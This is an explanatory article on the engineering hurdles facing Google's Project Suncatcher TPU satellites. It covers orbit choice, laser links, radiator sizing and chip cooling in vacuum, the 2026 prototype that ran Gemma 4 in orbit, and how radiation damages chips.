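# Engineering hurdles for Google's TPU satellites

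## What Google plans and what was said in May 2026

Project Suncatcher, which Google announced in November 2025, is a research project to run artificial intelligence (AI) on solar-powered satellites. The satellites would carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for training and running AI models. On 12 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was negotiating a launch deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Babu and Singh (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project*, that Google confirmed the talks the same day and had also discussed future launches with others.

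The two companies were rivals as well as prospective partners. According to the Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, SpaceX had applied to a US regulator to launch up to a million data-centre satellites of its own, and orbital computing was central to its pitch to investors before a planned stock-market listing. Google owned 6.1% of SpaceX, and a Google executive, Don Harrison, sat on the SpaceX board.

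The article has one sentence on engineering, about "major engineering challenges" that have made some industry experts doubt whether orbital data centres are feasible. The sentence doesn't specify the challenges or name the experts, and it refers to orbital data centres in general, including SpaceX's. Google's own researchers had described most of the specific hurdles six months earlier, and engineers outside the company had named several in interviews elsewhere. Some of the hurdles affect any computer in orbit, while others result from Google's design choices.

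### The proposed system

A data centre on Earth houses thousands of chips, connected by cables, that work on shared tasks and need a large supply of electricity and cooling. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) propose dividing this work among many small satellites. Each would have solar panels, TPUs, and radiators, which are panels that emit waste heat as infrared light. Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, would carry heat from the chips to the radiators. Lasers would carry data between satellites. Google has not decided how large each satellite would be or how many chips it would hold.

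Google wants to put TPUs in orbit for the sunlight. Above the atmosphere, the Sun delivers 1.361 kilowatts to every square metre that faces it, so a panel that faced the Sun continuously for a year would receive about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the advantage over a panel at mid-latitude on Earth at up to eight times, which implies roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square metre on the ground. Night removes half of the hours, and low sun, air and cloud remove about three quarters of the remaining energy.

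That factor applies to energy per square metre of panel and leaves out the cost of getting the panel into orbit. An operator on the ground could instead buy eight times as many panels, and batteries for the night. Google's economic case therefore depends on launch prices falling a long way. The company argues for starting now because it expects demand for computing to keep growing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that Google cut the energy used per query to Gemini, its AI model, by a factor of 33 in one year, but that use of AI products still grew faster than efficiency. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* also describes local officials in the United States who have begun to resist new server farms because of the land, grid capacity and cooling water they take.

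Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea of collecting solar power in space to "Reason", a short story that Isaac Asimov published in 1941. Most proposals since then have involved sending the power down to Earth, which has been a major obstacle. Suncatcher avoids this by using the electricity in orbit. Only data would cross the atmosphere, and the answer to a typed question is a few kilobytes.

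Google chose the orbit to keep the satellites in sunlight. They would fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground; Google's design study uses an altitude of about 650 km. A satellite at that height circles the Earth in about 98 minutes. In an unfavourable orbit, it would spend some 35 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow and need heavy batteries to keep its chips running. Google would instead use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that follows the line between day and night, so that the solar panels are almost always lit. The plane of the orbit has to turn once a year to stay above that line as the Earth travels round the Sun. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of this bulge turns the plane without using fuel.

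The orbit adds delay because a satellite above the line between day and night is never overhead at noon. For a user near the equator at midday, the closest part of the orbit can be almost a quarter of the way round the Earth, up to 10,000 km away. Light takes about 33 milliseconds to travel that far, and the signal has to go both ways. Someone typing a question would not notice the delay. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept it in return for the power, and they point out that higher orbits would also add delay and cost more to reach.

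Google's other main choice was to use many small spacecraft. Some designers prefer a single structure much larger than any rocket could carry in one piece. Starcloud, an American start-up, expects its orbital data centre to need five gigawatts by 2035, and its mock-ups show an enormous solar array. One advantage of a single structure is that ordinary cables can connect the chips inside it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people or robots would have to assemble it in space, that it could not easily dodge other objects, and that the frame holding it together would add mass. Small satellites can leave the factory complete, and an operator can add more over time. The researchers discuss eventually fitting terawatts of computing into the dawn-dusk band, though their nearer milestone is a system that performs about as well as one data centre on the ground.

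Dividing the machine among satellites creates two problems that a single structure would largely avoid. Each chip in a TPU cluster exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second, and between spacecraft that traffic has to go by laser. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the satellites need to stay near each other for enough light to arrive. The study's example has 81 satellites inside a circle of 1 km radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 m apart, and no operator has flown so many spacecraft so close together.

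Radio would be enough to link the satellites to the ground in a pilot project, but a full system would need lasers for this too. The beams would have to pass through turbulent air and track a ground station from a satellite moving at more than 7 km per second. The best demonstration that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite is NASA's TBIRD mission, which reached 200 gigabits per second from low Earth orbit in 2023, no more than a single TPU exchanges with its neighbours. Chips in orbit and chips on Earth could not share a task at anything near the speed of a data centre, so each job would have to run almost entirely in space.

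### Who named which hurdle

On 4 November 2025, Google published *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), a post by Travis Beals, who leads the project. Beals lists four hurdles: laser links as fast as the connections in a data centre, control of tight formations, the effect of radiation on TPUs, and the cost of launch. Towards the end, Beals adds three more that remain to be solved: heat, communication with the ground, and the reliability of hardware in orbit.

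The outside experts spoke at different times, and mostly about SpaceX's plans rather than Google's. Virginia Tech's *Researchers see potential benefits, astronomical challenges for orbital data centers* dates from May 2026, the same month as the Journal's article. It quotes two of the university's aerospace engineers, Samantha Kenyon and Brad Denby, on SpaceX's plan for a million satellites. Engadget's *Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth*, from February 2026, is also about SpaceX. Its interviewees include Kevin Hicks, a former NASA systems engineer who worked on the Curiosity rover; Scott Manley, who runs a popular YouTube channel on spaceflight; Andrew McCalip, a space engineer who has analysed the economics of orbital data centres; and Benjamin Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Lee had already spoken to Scientific American in late 2025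 for an article that covers Suncatcher.

| Hurdle | What Google had done by November 2025 | What outside experts said |
|---|---|---|
| Removing heat | Named it as future work | Hicks in Engadget: possible in theory, but the cooling system may not last. Manley in the same article: Starlink satellites already do it on a smaller scale. Lee in Scientific American: large radiators add mass |
| Radiation | Put a TPU in a proton beam | Lee in Engadget: the number of errors in the most advanced chips is unknown. Denby at Virginia Tech: current chips lack radiation hardening. McCalip in Engadget: AI models tolerate some errors |
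| Laser links between satellites | Sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a laboratory bench | Lee in Engadget: training needs so much coordination that it may be hard to do in orbit |
| Close formation flight | Simulated a cluster of 81 satellites | No comment |
| Repair | Named it as future work and suggested spare chips | Kenyon at Virginia Tech: today only astronauts can service a satellite. McCalip in Engadget: repair never makes sense |
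| Launch cost | Projected prices to the mid-2030s | Kenyon at Virginia Tech: doing something in space has never been cheaper than doing it on the ground. Lee in Scientific American: competing with Earth would take a very large number of launches |
| Data links to the ground | Named it as future work | No comment |

Google had experimental or calculated results for the four hurdles that Beals numbered, but none for heat or repair, both of which outsiders raised. These two could easily seem secondary to someone who read only Google's documents, because the post mentions them late and gives no figures. Outsiders probably didn't mention formation flight because SpaceX wants its satellites mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A satellite with enough chips to hold the model can do this without a neighbour 100 m away. Training a large model requires thousands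 of chips to exchange results continually, and Google's tight clusters are a way to make that possible.

According to Denby, each satellite in the SpaceX plan would hold one rack of chips about the size of a bookshelf and use roughly 150 kilowatts, as much as the whole International Space Station. Matching a single large data centre on Earth would take more of these satellites than the 9,000-plus that Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, then had in orbit. Solar arrays for that much power are large and heavy. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Jeff Thornburg, head of the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems, on the expense of launching them.

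Engadget's interviewees also raised the danger of debris, which Google's paper covers briefly as a design constraint. Aaron Boley, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, said that modelling of the region above 700 km already shows signs of Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Google's example orbit is only 50 km below that region, and a cluster of 81 satellites would have to avoid fragments without the satellites hitting each other.

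None of these engineers calls computing in orbit impossible. Hicks grants that the cooling can work in theory, and Kenyon describes "a very challenging engineering problem". On the other side, Beals claims only that neither fundamental physics nor insurmountable economic barriers rule the idea out. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, quotes Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, who says the plan sounds like science fiction but researchers have already proved much of the technology. The two sides are closer than the Journal's sentence suggests. They differ over how much the solutions will weigh, how long the hardware will last, and whether the whole system can compete with a data center on the ground.

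### The prototype

When the Journal's article appeared, Google had nothing in orbit. Quartz (2026) reported that month that Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Their builder was Planet Labs, which operates a large fleet of Earth-imaging satellites. According to Planet, the pair would test TPUs in space and fly in tandem with a fast data link between them. In November 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken of starting with "tiny racks of machines" and expected orbital data centres to look fairly normal in about a decade.

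Google launched one satellite first. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced the launch on 1 October 2026. A SpaceX Falcon 9 carried the satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission, in which many customers share one rocket. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and holds four TPUs. Google reached orbit some months earlier than it had promised, but without the second spacecraft, so it postponed the test of laser links, which will now use a pair of satellites due in 2027.

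Google wants to learn how the chips withstand the stress of launch and then the radiation and temperatures of space, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Rojas reports that a spacecraft endures up to ten times the force of gravity during the roughly ten-minute ride, and that individual components can experience 50 to 100 times. Engineers had prepared for this by shaking the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies a rocket produces. Beals called the mission "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all. Google hopes to operate the satellite for a year.

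Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reported within two days of the launch that Google had made contact with the satellite and that it was working as expected. Engineers then spent about three weeks checking its systems. In the last week of October, they sent the first prompt, a request for a haiku about being in space, to a copy of Gemma 4 loaded before launch. Gemma is a family of AI models that Google lets anyone download. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the poem came down as the satellite passed over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The team later requested limericks and asked the model about the state of the satellite's systems.

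Google's *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), published on 30 October, presents the haiku as the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. The claim applies only to TPUs, Google's own type of chip. Starcloud had launched a 60 kg satellite with an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor that data centres use for AI, about a year earlier.

Even so, the answer shows that at least one TPU survived the launch, that the satellite could power it, and that the chip could run a modern language model from start to finish. But the spacecraft generates at most one kilowatt and can run its chips only in bursts of 15 to 20 minutes. A one-gigawatt constellation, the size Beals mentions for the longer term, would need the output of a million such satellites.

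A haiku is also weak evidence of how well the chips withstand radiation or heat. A chip can produce a fluent poem minutes before a particle corrupts its memory, and a short run ends before months of heating and cooling can wear out a joint or a heat pipe. Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026) quotes the news site TechCrunch as saying that the next phase will test the chips under thermal stress and in the radiation of space. Those tests were still to come when the satellite sent its first response. By then, Google had reported that the satellite was healthy and published a few of the model's answers, but it had not released chip temperatures or error counts from orbit.

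## Removing heat in a vacuum

On the ground, moving air or water carries heat away from a data centre's chips, but a satellite has neither around it. Pan (2026), founder of the company Borrowing Arrows, argues in the World Economic Forum article *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* that heat may be the biggest obstacle the orbital computing industry faces. Promoters nonetheless often cite the temperature of space, about −270°C, as an advantage.

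Cold air or water cools an object by touching it and absorbing its heat. A vacuum contains almost no matter, so heat can leave a satellite only as infrared light, which every warm surface emits. Peike Li explains this on a personal blog and quotes a former NASA thermal engineer who called a satellite "an excellent thermos bottle".

Li also shows that the temperature of space has little effect on how much heat a radiator sheds. That depends almost entirely on the radiator's own size and temperature, because a surface emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, measured in kelvin (K), where 0°C is 273 K. A radiator at 350 K, or 77°C, emits about 280 million times as much heat as it would receive from a background at 2.7 K. If the sky were at −200°C instead, the radiator's net heat loss would fall by only 0.2%.

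Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Laser beams carry some energy away from the satellite, but Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats that share as negligible in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A satellite that uses 100 kW of electricity therefore has to radiate about 100 kW of heat. Turyshev assumes that a spacecraft needs 1.25 kW for every kilowatt that reaches its chips, so the chips on such a satellite would get 80 kW. Pumps, pointing, communications and wiring losses would take the other 20 kW. The solar panels also warm in the sunlight, but they can shed that heat from their own surfaces.

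### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only from hotter matter to colder, so each part along the path has to be cooler than the one before it. In Turyshev's temperature budget, the chip's temperature equals the radiator's plus the drops across the chip's package, the cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it), the coolant loop and the radiator panel. Turyshev does not quantify the individual drops, but simple estimates show where they arise.

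The heat first passes from the silicon through the package into a metal plate. Two metal surfaces that look flat touch at only a few points, so engineers fill the gaps with an interface material, usually a soft paste or pad. This layer matters more in orbit, where the gaps contain no air to carry part of the heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a design that must remove about 60 watts per square centimetre from its chips. At that rate, a layer of typical paste a tenth of a millimetre thick adds about 12°C to the chip's temperature, and a layer twice as thick adds 24°C.

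The heat has to travel from the plate to the radiator, which is often a metre or more away. Solid metal would be far too heavy for this. An aluminium bar one metre long would need a cross-section of half a square metre to carry 1 kW with a temperature drop of 10°C, and would weigh about 1.35 tonnes.

The heat pipes in Google's design do the same job at a small fraction of the mass. Evaporating a liquid takes so much energy that a water-filled pipe moves 1 kW with only 0.4 grams of vapour a second. A porous wick draws the condensed liquid back to the hot end, as a paper towel soaks up a spill, so the pipe needs no pump. Its temperature drops only a few degrees from end to end. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer such passive parts because they are more reliable. But a wick can return only a limited amount of liquid over a given distance. If the liquid evaporates faster than the wick can return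 it, the hot end dries out and the chip overheats.

For larger amounts of heat or longer distances, engineers pump a liquid through the cold plate and out to the radiator. To carry 100 kW, water that warms by 10°C must flow at 2.4 kg per second. Letting the water warm by only 5°C reduces the temperature lost along the way but requires twice the flow. Resistance in the pipes also rises, so the pump needs more than twice the power, and that power also becomes heat.

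At the radiator, the heat spreads from the pipes into a thin panel, and the parts furthest from a pipe run a few degrees cooler. Estimates of the total temperature drop vary widely. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility analysis, puts liquid coolant 15 to 25°C below the chip. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 40 to 45°C for Rubin, a recent Nvidia chip that draws 1.8 kW. Its coolant arrives at 45°C, and its transistors run at 85 to 90°C. That gap changes the size of the radiator by more than a third.

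### The size of the radiator

One face of a radiator sheds this much net heat per square metre:

q = εσT⁴ − α(D + R) − εE

The first term is the infrared the face emits. T is the face's temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴), and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter. The other terms are heat the face absorbs. D is direct sunlight, R is sunlight the Earth reflects, and E is the Earth's own infrared, each in watts per square metre of the face. The face absorbs a fraction α of the sunlight.

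White paint suits a radiator because it reflects most sunlight and still emits infrared almost as well as a black surface. Forethought uses a paint with an α of 0.09 and an emissivity of 0.92. But the paint also absorbs most of the Earth's infrared that reaches it, because a surface that emits a given wavelength well also absorbs it well. This is why ε appears in both the first and last terms.

With an emissivity of 0.9, a face emits 413 watts per square metre at 300 K, 605 at 330 K and 857 at 360 K. Its net cooling also depends on which way it points. In a dawn-dusk orbit, sunlight arrives roughly at right angles to the plane of the orbit. The solar panels can face the Sun while the radiator stands perpendicular to them, with only its thin edge towards the Sun, so D is close to zero. If the radiator's two faces point forwards and backwards along the orbit, the Earth fills about a quarter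 of each face's effective field of view. Each face then absorbs around 52 watts per square metre of the Earth's infrared and at most 9 of reflected sunlight. The table rounds the total to 60.

Turyshev makes less favourable assumptions. He reduces the emission by 15% because other parts of the spacecraft block some of the radiator's view, and assumes absorbed heat of 150 watts per square metre. The last column applies both figures to the same panel.

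| Radiator temperature | Emitted per face | Net per face, edge-on to the Sun | Panel area for 100 kW of heat, using both faces | Same panel with Turyshev's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W/m² | 353 W/m² | 142 m² | 248 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W/m² | 545 W/m² | 92 m² | 137 m² |
| 360 K (87°C) | 857 W/m² | 797 W/m² | 63 m² | 86 m² |

A larger temperature drop between chip and coolant requires a larger radiator. Suppose that a chip may reach 85°C, that the coolant in the radiator is on average 5°C cooler than when it left the chip, and that the radiator's surface is another 5°C cooler than the coolant. With a drop of 20°C from chip to coolant, in the middle of Forethought's range, the surface is at 55°C and a 100 kW satellite needs 94 m² of radiator. With the larger drop that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for Rubin, the surface is at about 33°C and the satellite needs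 130 m². Better chip packaging could therefore reduce the radiator's area more than a better radiator coating would.

Pointing errors would reduce cooling even more. A face with fresh white paint would absorb about 120 watts per square metre if it turned fully towards the Sun. If the paint had darkened until it absorbed 30% of sunlight, the face would absorb 408 watts per square metre, almost as much as it emits at 300 K.

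Existing satellites already shed a substantial fraction of this much heat. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the solar panels on one version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite produce 28 kW. A two-sided radiator panel of 26 m² at 330 K could shed that much heat. This supports Scott Manley's remark that Starlink does the same thing on a smaller scale, though a communications satellite transmits some of its power as radio waves and doesn't concentrate the rest in a few chips.

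### How hot the chips can run

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller, but the chips limit how hot it can run. Pan cites a proposal by Elon Musk to raise chip temperatures by 20% on the kelvin scale, which would cut the mass of the radiators by about half. The table shows a similar reduction in area, from 142 m² at 300 K to 63 m² at 360 K. Pan calculates that a 20% rise would make the chips 50 to 70°C hotter, which today's chips could not survive. According to Forethought, modern chips begin to throttle, or slow themselves down, at around 83 to 85°C, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60°C.

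Transistors leak some current even when they are switched off, and the leakage grows quickly with temperature. Designers can choose transistors that leak less, but these need a higher voltage, which raises the energy used by every operation. A hotter chip therefore produces more heat for the same work, which offsets part of the radiator's gain from running at a higher temperature.

Gaalema and colleagues estimate that with coolant at 45°C, a Rubin chip uses 0.213 joules for each token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces. At 60°C, the estimate rises 29% to 0.274 joules. By the equation above, a radiator at 60°C sheds only 23% more net heat per square metre than one at 45°C. To produce the same number of tokens, the hotter satellite would therefore need a slightly larger radiator, and its solar panels would have to supply 29% more energy to the chips.

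These figures are extrapolated from one published operating point, at 45°C, for Nvidia chips, so the best temperature for a TPU could be quite different. Still, they show why an engineer can't find the ideal temperature from the radiator equation alone. Turyshev's study takes the electrical power as given and so leaves out this feedback, although it lists leakage among the limits on temperature.

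A heat pump, the machine inside a refrigerator, could make the radiator hotter than the chips. To lift heat from 330 to 400 K, a perfect heat pump would use electricity equal to 21% of the heat it moved, and one with half that efficiency would use 42%. With this second pump, the radiator would have to shed the added energy too, but its area would still shrink by almost 40%. The satellite would need 42% more electricity and a large machine with moving parts, and Forethought judged the idea not worth the trouble.

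### Wings, liquid panels and combined panels

The International Space Station (ISS) keeps its radiators separate from its solar panels. Loops of ammonia carry heat to large radiator wings, which rotate according to the Sun's direction. Pan gives their capacity as 70 kW and their mass as about 7 tonnes. Keeping the radiators and panels separate lets engineers point each surface in its best direction and develop it independently, but it requires long pipes, rotating joints and a structure that unfolds in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have so far assumed this conventional division into solar panels, computers and radiators, but their study gives no size or temperature for the radiators.

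SpaceX has published more about AI1, the satellite it presented in June 2026. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a 110 m² radiator that unfolds in orbit and circulates liquid, with spare pumping loops. The radiator sits edge-on to the Sun and should shed about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two faces together, or 154 kW in total. This is just above the satellite's peak computing power of 150 kW, and SpaceX expects computing power to average 120 kW.

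By a rough estimate from the equation, this radiator's surface would average about 76°C at 1,400 watts per square metre, which is above the range that Forethought considers practical for coolant. At 120 kW it would average about 57°C, within that range. AI1 may run at its peak only for short periods while the liquid and metal absorb some of the heat, or SpaceX may have chips that tolerate hotter coolant. SpaceX announced the design before testing it in flight, and planned to launch two prototypes in early 2027.

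AI1's solar array is more than five times the area of its radiator. SpaceX expects roughly 250 watts from each square metre of array, so 150 kW requires about 600 m². Since the satellite needs these panels anyway, their backs might also be used to radiate heat.

Pan gives two reasons against using a solar array as a radiator. Solar panels need full sunlight, which a radiator should avoid. And if the chips are all in one place, their heat has to travel across the whole array, which requires thick, heavy conductors. Gaalema and colleagues try to avoid both problems by putting a small group of chips on every panel. Each panel is 1.7 m square and supplies about 1 kW to its chips. Thin solar cells cover the front, and a vacuum gap behind them keeps most of their heat away from the back. The back is a vapour chamber, a flat heat pipe 2 mm deep that spreads heat from a 7 by 20 cm chip module over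 the whole panel.

Each square metre of the back has to shed only about as much power as a square metre of solar cells generates, so it can stay cool. With highly efficient gallium arsenide cells and near-ideal insulation, Gaalema and colleagues calculate a back temperature of 24°C at an altitude of 600 km. Those cells may cost too much, so the main design uses a cheaper type that needs to stay at around 70°C. To keep them at that temperature, some of their heat has to leak through to the back, which warms it to about 35°C. The chip module would be only about 5°C warmer than the back, so the chips could run near 40°C. Rubin chips in a data centre on Earth run more than 40°C hotter.

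If the calculation holds, the cool chips will save energy. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that they would use 0.204 joules per token at these temperatures, a quarter less than with coolant at 60°C. The satellite also doesn't have to unfold a separate radiator, and the cooling has no moving parts.

Gaalema and colleagues base their estimate of 5°C on what they call a rough thermal analysis. The panel's vapour chamber works at about 4% of atmospheric pressure, so on the launch pad the outside air would press on each panel with a force equal to the weight of some 28 tonnes. They suggest filling the chambers with helium, which would escape through a small valve during the ascent, and then letting in the water. Each of the 16,000 panels on a satellite would have its own valve and water supply.

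The chips would also have to be small or slow. A Rubin at full power would need about 5 m² of panel. The largest panel Gaalema and colleagues consider is 4 m², because a vapour chamber spreads heat well only over about a metre. The grid of panels would be 20 m wide and 2.2 km long, so some chips would be far apart. Gaalema and colleagues therefore design for inference rather than training. Pan objects that spreading the chips out makes fast connections harder and means each chip needs its own radiation shield.

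Google's plan depends on fast connections between chips, so it has reason to start with the conventional layout. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect computing, power and cooling to merge eventually into a single structure, as the separate parts of a mobile phone merged into one chip. They connect that step with future computers in which each part exchanges data mainly with its neighbours. Such a computer would fit a wide, thin panel much better than a TPU cluster does.

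### Is cooling the main obstacle?

Pan and Forethought draw opposite conclusions from the same figure of 633 watts per square metre for a two-sided radiator at 20°C, which Pan takes from a Starcloud white paper. Pan considers the problem hard because a 1-megawatt (MW) data centre would need about 1,600 m² of radiator, roughly the area of an ice hockey rink, and a large data centre on the ground uses 1,000 times as much power. Forethought finds that cheap, light radiators would be sufficient.

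The number is about right, partly because two errors in Forethought's calculation happen to offset each other. The calculation applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared too, which omits about 48 watts per square metre of absorbed heat for each face exposed to the Earth. It also assumes full sunlight on one face, which adds about 123 watts per square metre that a panel edge-on to the Sun would avoid. Correcting both errors gives about 645 watts per square metre.

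For 1 MW of power delivered to the chips, Turyshev calculates a radiator area of 2,500 m² at 350 K. This area looks larger because it is sized for 1.25 MW of heat, which includes the extra power the spacecraft uses, and because the equation counts only one emitting face. A panel that emitted from both faces would need half the area. The table compares the estimates on the same basis.

| Estimate | Radiator temperature | Two-sided panel per MW of heat | Radiator mass per MW of heat |
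|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, with ISS hardware | 20°C for the area | 1,600 m² | 100 tonnes |
| Forethought, conservative case | 20°C | 1,580 m² | 5.7 tonnes |
| Forethought, warmer case | 40°C | 1,150 m² | 2.8 tonnes |
| Turyshev | 77°C | 1,000 m² | 10 tonnes |
| SpaceX AI1 | about 76°C, from the equation | 710 m² | not published |

The areas differ by a factor of little more than two, mostly because of temperature. The masses differ by a factor of 35, mainly because of different assumptions about how much a square metre of radiator has to weigh, including its pipes, pumps and supports.

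Pan's 100-tonne estimate scales up the radiator wings of the ISS, a 1990s design for a crewed station. Forethought points out that a computer's radiator could run much hotter than these wings, which the ammonia leaves at about −40°C. At 20 to 40°C, the same panel would emit 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat. That would cut Pan's estimate to between 30 and 40 tonnes, or somewhat more, since the ammonia enters the wings warmer than it leaves them. Pan's comparison therefore overstates the mass even for old hardware. Companies have also had little reason to make radiators lighter, because launch costs limited few earlier spacecraft as much as they would limit TPU satellites.

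Forethought's radiator masses are probably too low. It assumes carbon fibre sheets 1 to 1.5 mm thick and adds 50% for plumbing, which gives 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square metre. Forethought acknowledges that no one has flown a radiator like this at the scale of a data centre. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including puncture protection and the structure that unfolds the radiator, and uses 5 kg in his main example.

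The best experimental evidence in Forethought's analysis comes from carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground. Forethought infers from those tests that a full system could shed about 90 watts per kilogram, or 11 tonnes per megawatt. That mass is close to Turyshev's 10 tonnes and well above Forethought's own estimates. Until someone flies a large modern radiator, the most defensible figure seems to be about 10 tonnes per megawatt of heat, or one tonne for a 100 kW satellite.

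At that mass, cooling is a serious burden, but much the same kind of obstacle as the others. Pan puts 1 MW of advanced computing racks at around 10 tonnes, so the radiators would weigh about as much as the computers. In Turyshev's example, each kilowatt delivered to the chips requires 16.9 kg of solar arrays and 12.5 kg of radiators. Forethought also tests a pessimistic case in which radiators never improve on the ISS design. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, that would add over $8 billion to the cost of each gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground. At $100 per kilogram, it would add $3.5 billion.

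A radiator's lifetime is harder to estimate than its mass, and Kevin Hicks, the former NASA engineer, had doubts about it. Tiny meteoroids and pieces of debris can puncture a radiator and let its coolant escape. Turyshev models the hits as random events, so the expected number grows with the radiator's area and time in orbit. If a 100 m² radiator had a 10% chance of at least one puncture in five years, a 2,500 m² radiator would have a 93% chance. A large radiator needs separate sections and valves that can isolate a leak, and these add mass.

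Google's small satellites would each have a radiator that is a smaller target, and a leak would disable at most one satellite in the cluster. Heat pipes reduce the damage further because each is a separate sealed tube, so a puncture empties only one. Pan also warns that moving repeatedly between sunlight and shadow wears out hardware by making it expand and contract. Google's dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this, though chips would still heat and cool their own joints as they start and stop. The tight formation could also be a problem because satellites may block each other's view of the sky.

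### The prototype's short runs

Google was designing cooling systems for AI chips by September 2026, a week before the launch of its prototype, according to *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026). The prototype has 1 kW of solar power and runs only one TPU at a time, in bursts of 15 to 20 minutes.

Reports differ on whether heat or electrical power limits the length of these runs. Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, attributes the limit to overheating and puts it at 15 minutes. The Chinese technology news service 快科技, in *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026), also cites heat and explains that it has to pass through heat pipes to a radiator, so a TPU computes for about 15 minutes and then pauses to cool.

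That explanation is physically plausible. A chip can run for a while with a radiator too small for it, because the surrounding metal absorbs the excess heat. If the satellite turned its full 1 kW into heat and radiated none of it, 30 kg of aluminium would warm by about 33°C in 15 minutes and 44°C in 20 minutes. A satellite the size of a refrigerator could store the heat from a run this way and release it slowly afterwards.

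A shortage of power could produce the same pattern. The solar panels have to supply the TPUs, the computer that controls them, the radio and the pointing system. If these together draw more than 1 kW, a battery has to make up the difference and then recharge before the next run. The length of the pauses could help distinguish the two explanations, since it would depend on how long the metal takes to cool if cooling is the limit, or how long the battery takes to recharge if power is.

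If heat does set the limit, the cause is this satellite's design, since a two-sided panel of just under 1 m² at 330 K could shed 1 kW continuously. Google may have decided that a small test satellite didn't need such a panel, or the temperature may drop more between the chip and the radiator than the equation for a simple panel allows for. Runs of 15 minutes are long enough to test the interface material and the heat pipes with a working chip, but Google will need a more powerful satellite to test whether a large radiator can hold dozens of chips at a steady temperature for five years.

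## Keeping the chips correct under radiation

Chips in orbit also have to withstand fast charged particles. The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field keep most of these away from data centres on the ground. The particles degrade a chip over years, and a single one can corrupt a calculation. Google's tests suggest that a TPU could survive the gradual damage for much longer than a five-year mission. Corrupted calculations are harder to deal with, especially when thousands of chips train one model together.

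### How a particle harms a chip

A charged particle knocks electrons loose as it passes through a chip. The freed charge soon drains out of the silicon, but some positive charge stays trapped in the thin insulating layers around the transistors. As this trapped charge builds up over the years, the transistors switch at slightly different voltages and leak more current, and eventually a circuit may stop working.

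Engineers measure the exposure behind this slow damage as total ionizing dose, the radiation energy a chip absorbs per kilogram. One rad(Si) is 0.01 joules per kilogram of silicon. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a TPU in Google's orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rad in five years. The damage comes from trapped charge rather than heat, since 750 rad is only enough energy to warm the silicon by a hundredth of a degree.

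A single event effect is a fault that one particle causes immediately. If the particle frees enough charge inside a memory cell, the cell flips from 0 to 1 or back. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an AI chip for satellites, distinguishes these flips, called upsets, from transients, which are brief pulses in the circuits that do calculations. A pulse matters only if a storage cell captures it before it fades, which is more likely at high clock speeds. Both faults usually leave the hardware intact, so the chip works normally after rewriting the bit or repeating the calculation.

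Most protons pass through a chip without effect. A proton with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV) frees only about 500 electrons in each micrometre of silicon, which is usually too few to flip a bit. Occasionally a proton hits the nucleus of a silicon atom, and the fragments free hundreds of times as much charge over a short distance.

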